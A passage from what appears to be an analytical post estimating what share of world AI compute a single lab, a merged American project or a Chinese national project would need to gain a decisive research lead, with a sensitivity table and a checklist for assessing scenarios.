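**The single laboratory has no decisive lead at any value of *a*.** Its 15% is the top of Epoch AI's range for OpenAI's share of running compute at the end of 2025. DeepMind's 14% follows from Epoch AI's medians for the two laboratories, in which OpenAI is only 10% ahead. At that ratio, OpenAI would need three years to build a 0.3-year lead if *a* is 1, six years if *a* is 0.5, and fifteen if *a* is 0.2. To build the same lead in one year, it would need 18%, 23% or 51% of the world's compute, respectively.

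Errors in the estimates could change this conclusion. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that two overlapping ranges can hide a clear ranking when both depend on the same uncertain total. That doesn't help much here, because the OpenAI estimate comes mainly from its electric power and the DeepMind estimate from Google's chips. If OpenAI were at the top of its range and DeepMind at the bottom, OpenAI would have 2.2 times as much compute and would pass the short threshold at *a* = 1 and *a* = 0.5, but DeepMind could just as well be ahead.

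The result also depends on who counts as a rival. If the laboratory works closely with the American government and China is the only opponent, the laboratory has 15% of the world's compute to China's 5%. Its lead is two years, nine months or three months, depending on *a*, and passes the short threshold unless *a* is as low as 0.2.

**The merged American project passes the short threshold at every value of *a*, though sometimes barely.** Its 45% share of the world's compute is the top of the 35–45% range that the five largest American laboratories had combined. It passes the three-year threshold only if *a* is 1 and compute is measured in H100e.

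Both sides' shares have to be in the same unit. China has about 5% of the world's AI compute by processing power and 11% by electric power, so everyone else has 95% and 89%. If the merged project's chips are as efficient as the average chip outside China, its share by power is

45% × 89/95 = 42%

Dividing 42 by 11 gives a lead of 2.8 years at *a* = 1. Dividing 45 by 11 would mix units and give 3.1 years, wrongly putting the project past the long threshold. At *a* = 0.2, the project passes the short threshold by only a few days when measured in gigawatts. If it had 35% of the world's processing power instead of 45%, its lead would be three months, which is below that threshold.

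The merged project would also fail if everyone else combined against it. It would have 45% of the world's compute, but it would need 57% to get 0.3 years ahead of the others, even if research speed rose in proportion to compute.

**The Chinese national project is behind its nearest rival in both units.** To get 0.3 years ahead of an American laboratory that has 15% of the world's compute, it would need about 20%, 25% or 56%. If the American laboratories had already merged, it would need at least 59%, but only 55% would be left.

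This verdict depends on how many chips China has, and 5% is probably too low. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up every source it can find and gets 2.8 million H100e:

- 460,000 that Chinese companies bought legally from foreign suppliers
- 452,000 that smugglers brought in
- 904,000 that Chinese companies made
- just over a million that Chinese companies can rent abroad

That is 14% of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide. A separate estimate, based on the compute China's models need for training and serving customers, gave nearly the same number. The 90% range is still wide, from 1.8 to 4.8 million. Epoch AI's median for smuggled chips is almost 50% higher than ChinaTalk's. One of ChinaTalk's readers mentioned an official speech that put China's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million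 H100e, which is close to ChinaTalk's total without the rented chips.

If four-fifths of the 2.8 million were running, as Epoch AI assumes for the world when installation takes one quarter, China would have had 2.2 million H100e in operation. That is 1.3 times OpenAI's total and would give a lead of just under three and a half months at *a* = 1, slightly too short to pass. But a government probably couldn't gather every chip. If it got three-quarters of them, the share DeepCent has in AI 2027, the national project would be about level with OpenAI. It would also depend for more than a third of its compute on landlords in other countries, who could cut it off.

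China looks even stronger if running copies of a finished model is what matters. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip with little processing power but a lot of memory bandwidth. These count as only 224,000 H100e, or 1% of the world's total. Epoch AI puts the combined bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022 at 70 million terabytes per second. If an H20 has at least as much bandwidth as an H100, China's H20s alone account for about 8% of that.

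### What the model leaves out

The formulas assume that the projects start level, keep a constant speed, copy nothing, do not interfere with each other and use all their compute for research. The table drops one assumption at a time and shows the share of the world's compute a project would then need to be 0.3 years ahead of a rival with 5%.

| Change | *a* = 1 | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
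| None | 6.5% | 8.5% | 19% |
| Leader starts two months ahead | 5.7% | 6.4% | 9% |
| Leader starts two months behind | 7.3% | 11% | 34% |
| AI speeds up both projects on the same dates | 11% | 23% | Impossible |
| Half of the leader's extra progress leaks | 9% | 17% | Impossible |
| Rivals stop the leader after six months | 8% | 13% | 52% |
| Leader slows its rival by 40% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| Leader spends half its compute on customers, rival none | 13% | 17% | 37% |

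**Equal starting points.** A head start adds to a project's lead, so it lowers the share of compute the project needs, and a late start raises it. A project that begins 0.3 years ahead needs no more compute than its rival if it can keep up the same pace.

**Constant speeds.** Acceleration doesn't change the result if each project's speed depends only on the progress it has made by itself. The rival goes through the same stages as the leader and takes *k* times as long over each, so the formula still holds exactly.

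The required share rises if AI speeds up both projects on the same dates, for example because the leader sells its AI and the rival uses it for research. Dean lists average research speed multipliers of 4, 10, 50 and 2,000 for the four quarters of 2027. A rival that got all of these boosts would make as much progress that year as it would in 516 years without AI, but at its final pace it could repeat that progress in about three months. Any lead from before the last quarter would therefore make almost no difference. The leader would in effect have a quarter of a year to get ahead instead of a full year.

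Diminishing returns raise the share of compute needed for a long lead. At the growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues assume, the merged American project, with nine times its rival's effort, would see its lead settle at about two years instead of eight, short of the three-year threshold even at *a* = 1. A lasting three-year lead would require 27 times the rival's effort, which is impossible against a rival with 5% of the world's compute.

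The shares may not stay constant either. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% as much by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. If China's share fell by half, an American project would need only half as large a share to have the same multiple of China's compute.

The estimate assumes no copying, which would raise the required share. If half of the leader's extra progress reaches the rival at once, the rival always moves at least half as fast as the leader, so no share of compute can put the leader three years ahead in one year. A theft also raises the required share, because the leader has only the remaining time to build a new lead.

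The estimate assumes no attacks. If rivals can stop the leader early, the leader has to build the same lead in less time and so needs a larger share of compute. If the leader attacks its rivals, it needs a smaller share. A leader that slowed its rival by 40%, as happens to DeepCent in AI 2027, could get 0.3 years ahead with less compute than its rival. The effect is greatest when *a* is low, because the rival would then need a huge number of extra chips to make up for the lost speed.

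**The estimate assumes that all compute goes to research.** If both sides use the same fraction of their compute for research, the required share doesn't change. It rises if the leader uses a larger fraction to serve customers than its rival does. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 900,000 H100e for research and development in 2025. It tentatively infers from Google's research spending that DeepMind used around a million. So OpenAI may have slightly less research compute than DeepMind, even though it has slightly more compute in total.

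The merged American project is less sensitive to this. If it used half of its compute to serve customers and China used none, it would have 4.5 times as much compute for research as China and would pass the short threshold at every value of *a*. If we measure compute in gigawatts instead, it would have 1.9 times as much and would fail that threshold at *a* = 0.2.

### A checklist for a scenario's stated share

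1. Does the share count chips that the project can actually use, and does the rival's share use the same unit and date? If not, convert one of them before dividing.
2. Who is the nearest rival, and which others would join it in time? Divide by their combined share.
3. How much of each side's compute goes to research? Remove the rest from both shares.
4. Does the outcome survive if *a* is 0.5 or 0.2? If it needs *a* = 1, the scenario assumes that extra chips are never wasted.
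5. How long does the leader have? Multiply that time by *k* − 1, add any head start, and compare the result with the lead that the story needs.
6. What can the rival copy, buy or steal during that time? If half of the leader's extra progress leaks, the leader can't be more than twice as fast.
7. Who can attack whom before the lead is large enough to use?
8. What does the leader do with its lead, and how long does that take to build?
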